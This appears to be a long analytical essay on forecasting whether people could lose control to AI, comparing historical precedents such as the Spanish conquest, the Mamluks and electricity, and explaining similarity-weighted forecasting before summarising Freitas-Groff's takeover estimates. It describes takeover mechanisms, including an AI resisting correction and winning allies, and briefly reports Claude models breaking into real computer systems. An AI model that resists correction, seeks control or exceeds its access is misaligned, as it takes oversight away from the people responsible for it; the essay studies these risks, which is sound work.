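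A stronger party's dependence on people gives them bargaining power only if it needs their consent. Smallpox could reproduce only in humans, but it didn't need their consent to infect them. Its dependence still helped people get rid of it. Because the virus had no other host, vaccinators could cut it off everywhere, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

A powerful person's dependence on some people does not protect everyone else. Cortés relied heavily on warriors from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs. Tlaxcala received privileges under Spanish rule, but his need for allies did not protect the Aztecs. The owner of a powerful AI system would similarly need engineers and guards, and could pay them extremely well.

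People's power to refuse also shrinks as they come to rely on the system. Power station workers can turn off the electricity, but hospitals, water pumps and phones depend on it, so a long shutdown would hurt the public more than almost anything it was meant to prevent. AI could become equally hard to switch off, even if it never resisted.

### How dependence could disappear

Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader form of dependence. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to function. This second safeguard is easy to overlook because it has always been there. They point out that about 60% of US income has gone to labour for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Somebody can buy a coffee because farmers,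 shippers and baristas want to earn money, and can pay for it because other people need the customer's work.

If AI systems did most of this work better and more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers. People would then have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would have little effect, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to represent its citizens. Even cruel governments of the past needed people to farm, fight and keep records. That dependence gave people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit on governments even if no AI system ever sought power.

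Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that does not. Companies would also invest less in training people for jobs they expect to automate, which would make automation more attractive. Laws could slow this, but firms that profit from AI could spend some of the profits on changing those laws. People might keep a comfortable income while losing their influence over what the economy produces, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

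The argument is largely theoretical, and history could count against it, because workers' share of income stayed stable as tractors, assembly lines and computers spread. The paper's reply is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do that too.

Oil gives a partial test of the claim about states. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many of them are autocracies, as the argument predicts. But Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it remained one while saving much of the money in a public fund. This shows that good institutions can survive an easy source of revenue, but Norway still needs its citizens' labour, so it doesn't show that they would survive the end of paid work.

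The history of horses shows that a long period of dependence can be misleading. Railways increased the need for horses in the nineteenth century, because goods had to be moved between the station and the shop. Then trucks and tractors took over that work as well, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Someone who had judged the horse's prospects from its first eighty years alongside steam engines would have been far too optimistic. Unlike horses, people can act to protect their position, for example by voting, but Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose some of its influence too.

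For AI, much now depends on robots, because the work that keeps data centres running is largely physical. Robots already do many repetitive factory jobs, but repairing an unfamiliar machine in a cramped room is much harder for them. Even a robot that could replace a failed power supply would not make AI independent if people still made the robot's motors and mined the copper for them. People would keep some leverage until the whole chain ran without them. But they could lose most of it long before the last human job disappeared, just as ten skilled workers on strike have much less leverage over a company than ten thousand.

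Dependence on people is an obstacle that somebody would gain by removing, like the shortage of harvesters for rent in the Malaysian example. Every company that pays wages or waits for an electrician would gain, and none would have to intend any harm.

### Built into society

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, who distrusts most analogies for AI, has a more hopeful picture of the same process. He expects AI systems to be born into human society, unlike the aliens or wild animals that writers on AI risk often compare them to. Developers train them on human writing, so he thinks they will probably share many of our concepts, and he expects companies to design them for roles that people fill now. In his picture, they will work with people constantly and befriend hundreds of millions of them, and people will inspect them, evaluate them and choose which ones to keep. Extrapolating from the trends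 of 2024, Barnett also expects progress to be incremental and regulation to increase dramatically as AI's effects grow. He says that plenty could still go wrong.

Much of this has already happened. AI systems speak our languages and do recognisably human jobs, and METR studied Anthropic from the inside, although the company decided what METR could publish. Barnett's picture therefore counts against precedents in which two unfamiliar groups meet, such as the Spaniards and the Aztecs, and favours precedents from within a single society, such as children gradually taking over from their parents. Parents seldom regard this loss of control as a catastrophe, largely because they helped bring their children up.

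Sharing a society does not guarantee a good outcome, though. The Mamluks also grew up inside the society they later ruled, and their owners had converted them to Islam and spent years teaching them loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues, too, describe AI systems that people build, buy and welcome into every part of life. They expect a bad outcome because they think firms and states will stop needing people, while Barnett expects people to go on selecting and regulating those systems. The two sides disagree less about what AI will be like than about whether people will keep enough influence to do that.

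### When the features point in different directions

Forecasters will tend to look to computer worms and epidemics if they care most about copying, and to electricity if they care most about dependence. Both choices have some basis in late 2026, because anyone with the weights and the chips can copy an AI model almost without limit, but the model cannot run without power.

The features also affect one another. Copying speeds up research, and faster research could produce the robots and chip factories that would reduce AI's need for people. But the need for chips and electricians slows copying. If Tadepalli is right that added computing power explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, that need slows copying more than METR's figures suggest.

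The best precedent for AI may therefore change over time, so a forecast for 2028 may need different precedents from one for 2060. While AI needs people at every step, as it does now, the early decades of electricity may be a reasonable guide. If people still own and staff everything but rarely make the decisions, the last Merovingian kings would be a better guide. If robots eventually do the physical work as well, the gorillas' situation would become much more relevant.

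There could also be a long period in which AI systems are far more capable than people in many ways but still depend on them. The East India Company's rule in India was somewhat similar. In early 1857 its army had roughly seven Indian soldiers for every European one, and it had ruled large parts of the country in this way for about a century. That year many of the Indian soldiers in the north rebelled, and the British lost control of Delhi for four months. After putting down the rebellion, the British kept a much higher proportion of European soldiers in India and put nearly all the artillery in European hands, to avoid depending so heavily again on people who might refuse to obey.

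## Which precedents remain when the features are applied together?

The five features favour different precedents, so forecasters who think several of them matter have to compare each precedent on all five. The table below does this for eight cases.

Each row has a counterpart to advanced AI, such as the Spaniards in the conquest or the bomb itself in the row on nuclear weapons. The counterpart gets a "yes" for agency if it can foresee and prevent correction, and a "partly" if it only pursues goals. Speed is relative to how quickly the other side can respond. A "yes" in the last column means the counterpart needs the cooperation of those it might overpower.

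| Precedent | Agency | Capability gap | Replicability | Speed | Dependence on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans among other animals | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Spanish conquest of the Americas | yes | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Corporations and states | yes | partly | no | no | yes |
| Electricity and steam power | no | no | partly | no | yes |
| Nuclear weapons | no | partly | no | yes | yes |
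| Invasive species and pathogens | partly | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Domesticated animals | partly | no | partly | no | yes |
| AI systems to date | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes |

### Cells that could be marked differently

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that firms and states are agents, though some people would object to calling a corporation one. He counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. In his view, firms and states qualify because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not qualify as a group. Firms and states can also foresee correction, since they hire lobbyists and keep armies, so they get a "yes". Dogs and rats meet List's conditions but cannot foresee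 a new law. Viruses do not meet the conditions, and the row on invasive species and pathogens gets its "partly" only because it puts rats and viruses together.

Corporations have a capability gap over individuals in some kinds of work but not others. No single engineer could design a modern airliner, but a large company can. Yet in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Groups do much better than individuals when they can divide the work, and chess is hard to divide. Corporations also cannot copy themselves easily, because a new branch needs new staff.

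The gap between the Spaniards and the Aztecs was narrower than many people assume. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, points out that the Spaniards' early guns took about two minutes to reload, and that many of the men switched from metal armour to Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Others in the discussion after his talk thought metal armour mattered more than he suggested. According to one comment there, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, so the conquest gets a "yes" for dependence. It gets a "partly" for speed because the Spaniards thought no faster than the Aztecs but brought down the empire within about two years of landing.

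Humans get a "yes" for speed, although our abilities grew slowly by the standards of AI. Kohler (2024), in *Analysis of key AI analogies*, notes that our ancestors' brains took about 1.8 million years to double in volume, while the computing power used to train large AI models was growing about fourfold a year. Humans still get a "yes" because the slow evolution of their brains made no difference to the moa they hunted.

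Nuclear weapons count as fast because they arrived before governments could agree on how to control them. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945. In 1946 it proposed putting the technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Whether the weapons are easy to copy is less clear. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and one of them recounts how Soviet spies got through the security of the American bomb project. The design was therefore easy to copy, but each bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, so the weapons do not count as easy to copy. AI chips are a similar bottleneck, but one chip can run copies of many different models, whereas a bomb's material can be used only once.

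The "yes" for the speed of pathogens is easier to defend. A comment on *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* quotes the columnist Ezra Klein on the early weeks of Covid, when people could see lockdowns coming but life went on as normal because governments could not change policy as fast as the virus spread.

Domesticated animals are in the table because people bred them to fill particular roles, much as developers train AI. However, breeders can't produce exact copies, and the capability gap is reversed, since people are more capable than the animals. Domesticated animals can also stop depending on people. Cats that went wild in Australia have helped wipe out more than 20 native mammal species, so they belong in the row on invasive species instead.

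### Requiring all the features, or most of them

The strictest similarity criterion admits only precedents that have all five features. No precedent in the table meets it, not even AI to date. If "partly" also counts, AI to date is the only precedent left, because every other row has at least one "no".

Forecasters who expect advanced AI to manage without people should look for a "no" in the last column instead, which leaves only the row for invasive species and pathogens. A virus has no goals, so only animals such as rats qualify. In 1918 rats got ashore from a ship that had run aground at Lord Howe Island, off Australia, and they soon wiped out five kinds of bird. Unlike AI developers, the birds had not built or trained the rats, and they never had a way to switch them off. A rule this strict excludes nearly every precedent and keeps one that few forecasters would choose.

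A looser rule would require most of the features. Suppose a "yes" earns one point and a "partly" half a point, and a precedent needs three points out of five. AI to date passes with four. Humans among other animals, the Spanish conquest, and invasive species and pathogens each pass with three. Corporations and states fail with two and a half, as do nuclear weapons. Domesticated animals have two points, and electricity and steam power have one and a half.

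But one could reasonably treat copying and speed as a single feature, the ability to grow quickly, since copying is one of the main ways AI could do so. Suppose the merged feature gets the average of the two scores. There are now four features, so the 60% pass mark is 2.4 points. The conquest passes with 2.75 and humans with 2.5. Corporations and states, which scored zero on both copying and speed, now pass with 2.5. Invasive species and pathogens, which had full marks on both, lose a point and fail with 2. Merging the two features therefore changes which precedents pass, without any new evidence about them.

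Splitting a feature into several gives it more weight. How fast an AI thinks, how fast its ability grows and how fast it spreads through the economy are different things, but a forecaster who gave each its own column would count speed three times.

Adding features can also change which precedents remain, and there are many possible features to add. Kohler lists similarities and differences between AI and seven things people compare it to, including aliens, climate change, electricity and nuclear fission. He thinks no precedent would closely match AI on the fifty or more features that matter for governing it. One difference on his list, that many AI services have a free version and electricity does not, has no obvious connection with whether people will stay in control.

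Kohler's comparison with aliens reveals a more serious omission from the table. People make AI and can edit its weights, but they would have no such access to an alien's mind. This difference directly affects whether people can correct a system, so it passes the causal test for relevance. With a sixth column for whether the weaker side made the stronger one, the pass mark becomes 3.6 out of six, and AI to date is the only precedent that passes. Nuclear weapons and corporations come next with 3.5, ahead of the conquest and humans among other animals, which both scored higher than them with five columns.

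### Starting from a mechanism

Counting shared features goes wrong because it treats every feature as relevant to every outcome. A better method is to first specify how people might lose control, then require only the features that mechanism depends on.

If the worry is that an AI system takes control and resists people's attempts to regain it, the system must be able to foresee correction and have some advantage in the abilities that decide the struggle. Copying and speed would make a takeover easier but are not essential, and dependence on people does not rule one out. In Kokotajlo's account, a conqueror wins by persuading people to obey, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. He therefore thinks an AI system could start with few resources and take over without godlike technology.

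Three rows have a "yes" for agency and at least a "partly" for capability: humans among other animals, the Spanish conquest, and corporations and states. The animals are a doubtful case, because gorillas were never in charge of humans and so could not lose control of them. Gorillas are a better precedent for living beside a stronger party. The Mamluks and the mayors of the palace fit loss of control more closely, because both served the rulers they overthrew.

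This class should also include failures. Kokotajlo began with Cortés and Pizarro, expected there were others like them, and after about twenty minutes of searching found a third, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and he did not know how many attempts had failed elsewhere. Japan also belongs in the class. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, but it rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines, and no foreign power colonised it.

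Suppose instead that people lose influence gradually because firms and governments stop needing them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional and caused by many systems rather than a single agent. A precedent for it therefore doesn't need to involve agency. It also doesn't need to involve a large strategic advantage, because AI only has to do people's jobs well enough and more cheaply. The essential feature is the replacement of whatever gave people their influence. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers.

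This mechanism excludes the conquest, nuclear weapons and epidemics, but it includes governments funded by oil. It also separates steam power from electricity, which share a row of the table. In the first Industrial Revolution, many labourers lost their work to machines, and real wages stagnated or fell for about fifty years while the owners of capital gained. According to Kohler, factories that adopted electricity mostly replaced one artificial source of power with another, so electrification never caused much fear of mass unemployment. Steam power is therefore a precedent for gradual loss of influence, and electricity is a much weaker one.

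The mechanism can also change which party in a precedent represents AI and which represents us. In the table, domesticated animals represent AI because people bred them for particular jobs. But when tractors replaced horses, the tractors represented AI and the horses represented us. A "yes" on whether horses depend on people is reassuring under the first reading but alarming under the second, because horses still depended on their owners long after the owners had stopped needing their work.

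Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual loss leave out how people would respond. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, he argues, each change reinforces the others and nothing pushes back. He expects people to organise and governments to take different paths, possibly before AI is very powerful, because people act on what they expect to happen. For example, if enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Kulveit and colleagues can partly answer this, since they expect firms to spend some of their AI profits on resisting this pushback.

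Jedlička's objection seems right about which cases to admit. The precedents for gradual loss of influence should include people who fought back, such as the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, so they failed. But in 1847, after years of campaigning, Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours' work a day, though hardly any mill workers could vote. The 1847 law counts against the idea that people simply drift into losing their influence. It is weaker evidence about a world without paid work, because the mills could not run without the workers.

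Another possibility is that a few people use AI to control everybody else. Here the bomb is a useful precedent despite its "no" for agency, because its owners supply the goals. Hatz lists many differences between the two technologies, including that nuclear weapons have a narrow purpose while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that private companies do much more of the work on AI. But she found that much of the research she reviewed does not depend on the two being closely similar. Some of it uses the failure of the 1946 plan to argue that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's lead. That lesson is about how governments behave when one of them is ahead, so it could also apply to AI.

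People who start from different mechanisms can therefore use different precedents without contradicting each other. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) takes a similar view, comparing AI to nuclear technology on catastrophic risk and to the Industrial Revolution on economic change. But it also concludes that AI is governable in most respects because writing, printing, industry and the internet all eventually became governable. None of these technologies has goals of its own, so their history doesn't address the worry that an AI system might resist correction.

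### AI systems to date

Present AI systems seem to be the best precedent. They have the highest score in the table, and their likeness to future systems doesn't depend on historical interpretation. Future systems will probably come from the same companies and similar training methods, and operators will be able to copy them in the same way. If we want to know whether copies make the same mistakes, or whether filters can stop a determined agent, we should study existing systems rather than historical cases like the Aztecs.

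The AI systems in the record are a much poorer guide to systems that are stronger than people. Developers have been able to retrain or withdraw their models, but no model has yet been capable enough to resist much. For the first mechanism, the important question is what happens when a system could win. Cortés and the Mamluks were in that position, but none of these AI systems has been.

Even small steps up in ability can be hard to foresee from weaker systems. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* gives an example from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 in several sizes, each trained to predict the next piece of a text. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right piece a probability of about 17.7%, and a version with 13 billion gave it about 14%, so the two were almost equally good by this measure. But when researchers asked them to subtract one three-digit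 number from another, the smaller model was right 9.2% of the time and the larger one 94.2%.

Judged by the features in the table, the smaller model was the closest possible precedent for the larger one, yet it would have badly misled anyone who used it to forecast subtraction. The jump may look sharper than it was because a test like this gives no credit for an answer that is off by one digit, though for many purposes such an answer is still wrong. A forecaster should therefore trust the record of present systems most about the next generation and about questions that don't depend on AI being more capable than people.

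The same essay argues that there will probably be no clear moment when AI becomes stronger than people. Top mathematicians have different strengths, and none of them could prove everything the others can. AI and people could likewise each remain better at different things for a long time. Present systems would then stay informative for longer, because people would still have some abilities they could use to correct AI.

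### What the table leaves out

The table's eight rows are a small selection. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 ways people describe AI. Many, such as "black box", "alien", "god-like AI" and "autocomplete on steroids", could not be precedents because they have no past outcome to forecast from. Others are already in the table under another name, such as "animal" and "critical strategic asset", for which the survey's example is nuclear weapons.

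Two of the descriptions point to gaps in the table. One compares AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracies, all of which turn large amounts of information into decisions. The table covers bureaucracies under states but has no row for markets. An unorganised collection of people is not an agent under List's definition, so markets lack the agency needed for a takeover. But they are a good precedent for gradual loss, which can happen without anyone intending it, as when a fall in the price of wheat ruins a farming town.

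The other description is "slave", which some writers use to argue that people should own and direct AI systems completely. The history of slavery belongs in any class of agents whom others tried to keep under control, and the Mamluks are only one part of it. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their owners. They later defeated an army Napoleon sent, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. The class also has to include the places where slaveholders kept control for centuries, mostly by force. A loss of control can be a good thing, since in Haiti it ended slavery.

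An experiment described in Maas's survey shows why it is worth filling in the columns before arguing about names. In 2011, researchers described crime as a "beast" to some people and as a "virus" to others, then asked what the authorities should do. Most people in both groups wanted tougher policing, but the majority was smaller in the virus group, which put more weight on measures like those used in public health. Calling AI a new species or the new electricity could sway forecasters in the same way. They would at least notice this if they had to say which of the five features a new species and the power grid share with AI.

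## Can precedents be weighted by similarity instead of chosen?

When a precedent needs three points out of five to count, a half-point difference admits the Spanish conquest and excludes corporations and states. A forecaster can avoid the cut-off by keeping every precedent and giving each one a similarity weight, which sets how much it counts toward the forecast.

Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, introduce the idea with a doctor who has to tell a patient how likely a treatment is to work. She has records of many earlier patients, but they differ from this one in age, sex and heart condition. If she counts them all equally, she ignores differences that may matter. If she counts only the patients who match this one in every respect, she may have a handful left, or none. So she could count everyone and give more weight to the patients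 who are more similar. When the outcome either happens or doesn't, her forecast is

p = Σ s(i)·y(i) / Σ s(i).

Here y(i) is 1 if the outcome occurred in past case i and 0 if it didn't, s(i) is that case's similarity weight, and Σ is the sum over all past cases. The forecast is the total weight of the cases where the outcome occurred, divided by the total weight of all the cases.

Both methods that the doctor was unhappy with are special cases of this formula. If every weight is the same, the weights cancel out and p is the plain base rate. If identical cases have a weight of 1 and all others have 0, p is the base rate among identical cases. Advanced AI has no identical cases, so the second set of weights makes the formula divide zero by zero, and any usable forecast has to use weights between these two extremes.

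Statisticians have used averages like this since the 1950s and call them kernel methods (Argenziano and Gilboa 2018). Psychologists have a similar model of how people learn from remembered examples.

### Why take an average?

Many other formulas would also give more weight to similar cases. Billot and colleagues derive this one from two axioms about how a forecaster's beliefs should depend on the cases they have seen. One axiom is that the order of the cases doesn't matter. A forecaster who thinks recent cases are more relevant can still satisfy this axiom by listing the date as one of the features.

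The other axiom is about pooling precedents. Suppose that past conquests alone would lead someone to put the chance of people losing control to AI at 60%, and past technologies alone would lead them to put it at 5%. Someone who reasons the same way from both should arrive at an estimate strictly between 5% and 60%.

Billot and colleagues prove that anyone whose beliefs satisfy both axioms is, in effect, taking a weighted average. Each past case has a fixed positive weight and would lead to some belief on its own, and the belief from any collection of cases is the weighted average of those separate beliefs. Conversely, every weighted average of this sort satisfies the axioms. To get the exact formula above, they also assume that an outcome nobody has seen gets a probability of zero and that the names of the outcomes make no difference.

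The argument depends mostly on the pooling axiom. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, defend the axiom with the example of a patient, Mary, who asks two doctors whether her operation is more likely to succeed than to fail. The doctors reason in the same way but have seen different patients, and both say the operation will probably succeed. Mary could insist that they combine their records before she believes them, but most people would be reassured that the doctors agree, and anyone who is reassured is relying on the axiom.

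The 2005 theorem covers only forecasts with three or more possible outcomes, such as people keeping control, sharing it or losing it. The reason is geometrical. With three outcomes, we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Take three cases, A, B and C. The belief from all three must lie on the line between the belief from A and the belief from B and C together. It must also lie on the line between the belief from B and the belief from A and C together. Two different lines cross only once, so the axioms settle where the belief is. With two outcomes, every belief is a point on the same line from 0% to 100%, and there is no crossing to find. (For the same reason, the theorem also requires that the beliefs in the triangle don't all happen to lie on one line.)

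With two outcomes, a forecasting rule can satisfy both axioms even though no fixed weights reproduce it. Suppose a forecaster squares the number of cases with the outcome and the number without it, then divides the first square by the sum of the two. One case of each gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. One case with the outcome and three without it give 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The 50% forecast requires the two kinds of case to have equal weights, but equal weights would make the second forecast 25%.

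Forecasts about AI usually have two outcomes, because the question is whether people lose control. *Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) proves the two-outcome case separately, with four axioms. The forecaster must be able to rank all possible estimates by likelihood. An estimate that beats another on each of two sets of data must also beat it on the two combined. Enough repetitions of one body of evidence must be able to outweigh any other. And when all the past cases have the same features, the best estimate must be their plain average, which rules out the squaring trick.

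These axioms allow any positive ratios between the weights, and only the ratios matter, since doubling every weight changes nothing. One forecaster could give the Spanish conquest a hundred times the weight of electricity and another could do the opposite, and both would satisfy the axioms. Billot and colleagues think people should ultimately estimate the weights from past data, which is hard to do with so few precedents.

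### Four invented precedents

Suppose we judge four precedents on the same five features as before. They differ from advanced AI on one, two, three and four features respectively. People lost control only in the first case. With equal weights, the forecast probability that people lose control of AI is 25%.

If each case has the weight e^(−mismatches), every extra mismatch divides its weight by about 2.72. The forecast then rises to 64%, because the only case in which people lost control is also the one most like AI.

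Suppose the first case's only mismatch with AI is on speed, and no other case has that mismatch. If we think speed is important enough to count a mismatch on it triple, the first case gets the same weight as a case with three ordinary mismatches, and the forecast falls to 20%, below the plain base rate.

| Case | Mismatches with AI | Did people lose control? | Weight | Weight if speed counts triple |
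|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (speed) | yes | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| Second | 2 | no | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Third | 3 | no | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Fourth | 4 | no | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Forecast | | | 64% | 20% |

We went from 64% to 20% without learning anything about the past. We could even have done so by accident, by giving each of the three kinds of speed its own column when the first case differed from AI on all three.

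The forecast also depends on how steeply the weights fall with distance. Counting every mismatch double would raise the original 64% to 86%, and counting every mismatch half would lower it to 46%. Gilboa and colleagues mention 1/(1 + distance) as another natural choice, which gives 39%, or 24% if speed counts triple.

One argument for the exponential version comes from *Axiomatization of an Exponential Similarity Function* (Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2004), which lists five conditions under which weights must fall exponentially with distance. Several are hard to object to, such as the condition that a case should count for less as it moves further away in the same direction. The condition that forces the exponential shape is more doubtful. It requires the forecast to stay the same if all the past cases lie in one direction from the new one and all move further away by the same amount.

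For AI this seems wrong, or at least incomplete. Suppose someone points out ten more features on which all four of our precedents differ from AI. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the forecast is still 64%, though the precedents are now very poor evidence. With weights of 1/(1 + distance), the forecast would drop to 28%, close to the plain base rate. That is more sensible but still doesn't show how poor the evidence is. A forecaster could show this by also publishing the total weight. On a scale where an identical case weighs 1, the four precedents together weigh 0.57 before the ten features are added and about 0.00003 afterwards.

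### Does weighting work better than choosing?

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, compared choosing the most similar precedent with weighting precedents by similarity. They used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They asked experts to list similar cases, rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and say which of several possible outcomes it matched. Experts who did not use this method picked the right outcome 32% of the time, barely above the 28% expected from guessing. Predicting the outcome of each expert's most similar case was right 46% of the time. Pooling all the cases was right 40% of the time when each case counted equally, and 39% when Green and Armstrong added up the similarity ratings for each outcome and picked the highest.

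So the weights added nothing, and using the single closest case did better than pooling. But eight conflicts are too few to conclude much from a gap of six or seven points. Green and Armstrong also scored only whether the chosen outcome was right. A forecaster who copied the closest precedent for AI would have to predict either that people will lose control or that they won't, while a weighted average could give a probability such as 30%.

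The test gives a better reason to use a fixed rule, whichever one it is. In 22 forecasts, the experts went against the cases they had just listed. They were right in 25% of those forecasts, while the closest-case rule would have been right in 45%. People seem to be better at remembering relevant cases than at using them to make a forecast.

Weighting has done better elsewhere. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, forecast film revenues from similar films and beat the usual regression models. In a separate study of private-equity investments, they found that a whole reference class was a better guide than a few cases the decision maker already knew well. But thousands of films have recorded revenues, while AI forecasters have only a few precedents and their own opinions about similarity, so they are in a position much more like that of Green and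 Armstrong's experts.

### When there is only one precedent

If the conquest of Mexico were the only precedent, the formula would give s × 1 / s, which is 100%. The similarity weight s cancels out, so the result is the same however little Cortés resembles an AI system. Billot and colleagues call this result quite extreme and say they intend the formula for large databases.

If all the precedents ended the same way, any weighting of them gives the same forecast. None of them ended in human extinction, so the forecast of extinction is 0% under any weighting.

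In the more general version of the theorem, a single case doesn't have to lead to certainty. A forecaster could say that the conquest of Mexico alone would persuade them of a 60% chance that people lose control to AI, then average that with what the other precedents suggest. But the 60% is a further judgement that can't be derived from history. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023), which builds such a mixture for AI, deals with this problem for past inventions by starting from the equivalent of half a case with the outcome and half a case without it. One precedent with the outcome then gives 75%, and a long record without extinction gives a small probability instead of zero.

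### When AI goes beyond every precedent

An average can't exceed the highest number in it. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature, x. Among many cases where x is 1, the outcome happened 10% of the time. It happened 20% of the time where x is 2, 30% where x is 3, and 40% where x is 4. For a new case where x is 5, the natural forecast is 50%. But with equal numbers of cases at each level and weights that fall by a factor of e with each step away from 5, the weighted average is only 35%. No choice of weights based on x can raise it above 40%.

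The pooling axiom causes this. In a similar example from the 2006 paper, the past cases are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on through (5, 5), and the task is to predict the second number when the first is 6. Any one of these points alone makes 5 look like a better guess than 6. Together, the five points lie on a straight line, which makes 6 the obvious answer. The axiom rules this out because it doesn't allow pooled data to reveal a pattern that none of the parts contains.

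Averaging precedents weighted by similarity could understate the danger from AI, because people worry about AI largely where it goes beyond the precedents, for example by copying itself faster than any army could recruit. Suppose weaker parties have lost control more often when the capability gap was larger. If the gap between AI and people became larger than any in the record, the weighted average would be too low even if every number in it were right.

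A related fault is that every difference lowers a precedent's weight, including differences that make the outcome more likely. An AI system that needed no human allies would be less like Cortés, who needed them, but would find it easier to take control. The formula would therefore give the conquest less weight and lower the forecast when it should raise it.

The obvious remedy is to extend the trend, but in the example above a straight line gives 110% at x = 11, so the trend has to bend somewhere, and the data don't show where. Deciding where takes a theory of why the outcome becomes more common as x increases, which raises again the question Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about, whether a trend survives a change in its causes. The trend could also run the other way. If governments have been getting better at controlling each new dangerous technology, an average over all of them will make AI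 look more dangerous than it is.

### When one precedent affects another

The doctor's records have an advantage over history because one patient's operation usually doesn't affect the next patient's, though it might if the surgeon is being sued over the last failed one. Gilboa and colleagues contrast this with estimating the chance of another war in the Middle East within a year. Armies learn from each war, and each war achieves some goals and leaves others unmet, so a past war is evidence about the next one but also changes how likely it is. Gilboa and colleagues don't think the axioms or the formula are very plausible in such cases, and they doubt that an objective probability can be meaningfully defined.

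The precedents for AI are linked in this way. When Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, he was following a method that Cortés had used on Moctezuma, so counting Mexico and Peru as two separate cases partly counts the same evidence twice. In the invented example, replacing the first precedent with two such conquests, each with one mismatch, would raise the forecast from 64% to 78%.

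Links between cases can also make an outcome less likely. Japan's rulers knew that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and this was one reason they signed treaties with the Western powers in the 1850s instead of fighting. China's defeat therefore made a Japanese defeat less likely. In a similarity-weighted average, however, China's defeat could only raise the forecast probability of a Japanese defeat, and would raise it more if the two countries were more alike.

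The precedents most similar to advanced AI are also the most closely linked to it. After Claude models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic responded with new tests and training. The four break-ins are evidence that AI agents will do such things, but the response may have made the next one less likely. A forecaster who counts them as four heavily weighted cases includes the evidence but misses the effect of the response. Merging linked cases, for example by treating all the Spanish conquests as one, would prevent double counting. It would not account for the responses, because no past case includes what people will do after they have seen it.

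## What did a weighted mixture give for AI catastrophe?

Freitas-Groff's 2023 report contains what is probably the fullest mixture of precedents for AI catastrophe. It won a second prize of $37,500 in the AI Worldviews Contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Freitas-Groff calls it a rough, non-academic exercise that needed many subjective judgement calls.

He estimates two outcomes of superhuman AI, human extinction and the share of the resources now available to people that AI will come to control. He gives both over ten years, over fifty years and without a time limit. His six reference classes are newly capable species, known extinction threats such as asteroids and engineered germs, corporations and governments, past inventions, AI systems to date, and defective products such as recalled cars.

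The table gives his fifty-year results. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, while the geometric mean averages orders of magnitude.

| Reference class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Resources controlled, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% | |
| Corporations and governments | | | 20% |
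| Past inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% | 13.7% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 0.14% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | 0.06% | |
| Combined | 3.75% | 0.032% | 15.7% |

Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, then lowers them for estimates that largely repeat each other and occasionally raises the weight of one with a strong intuitive case. The similarity formula instead calculates weights from features. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes. Given that order, the species class must supply more than half of the combined 3.75%.

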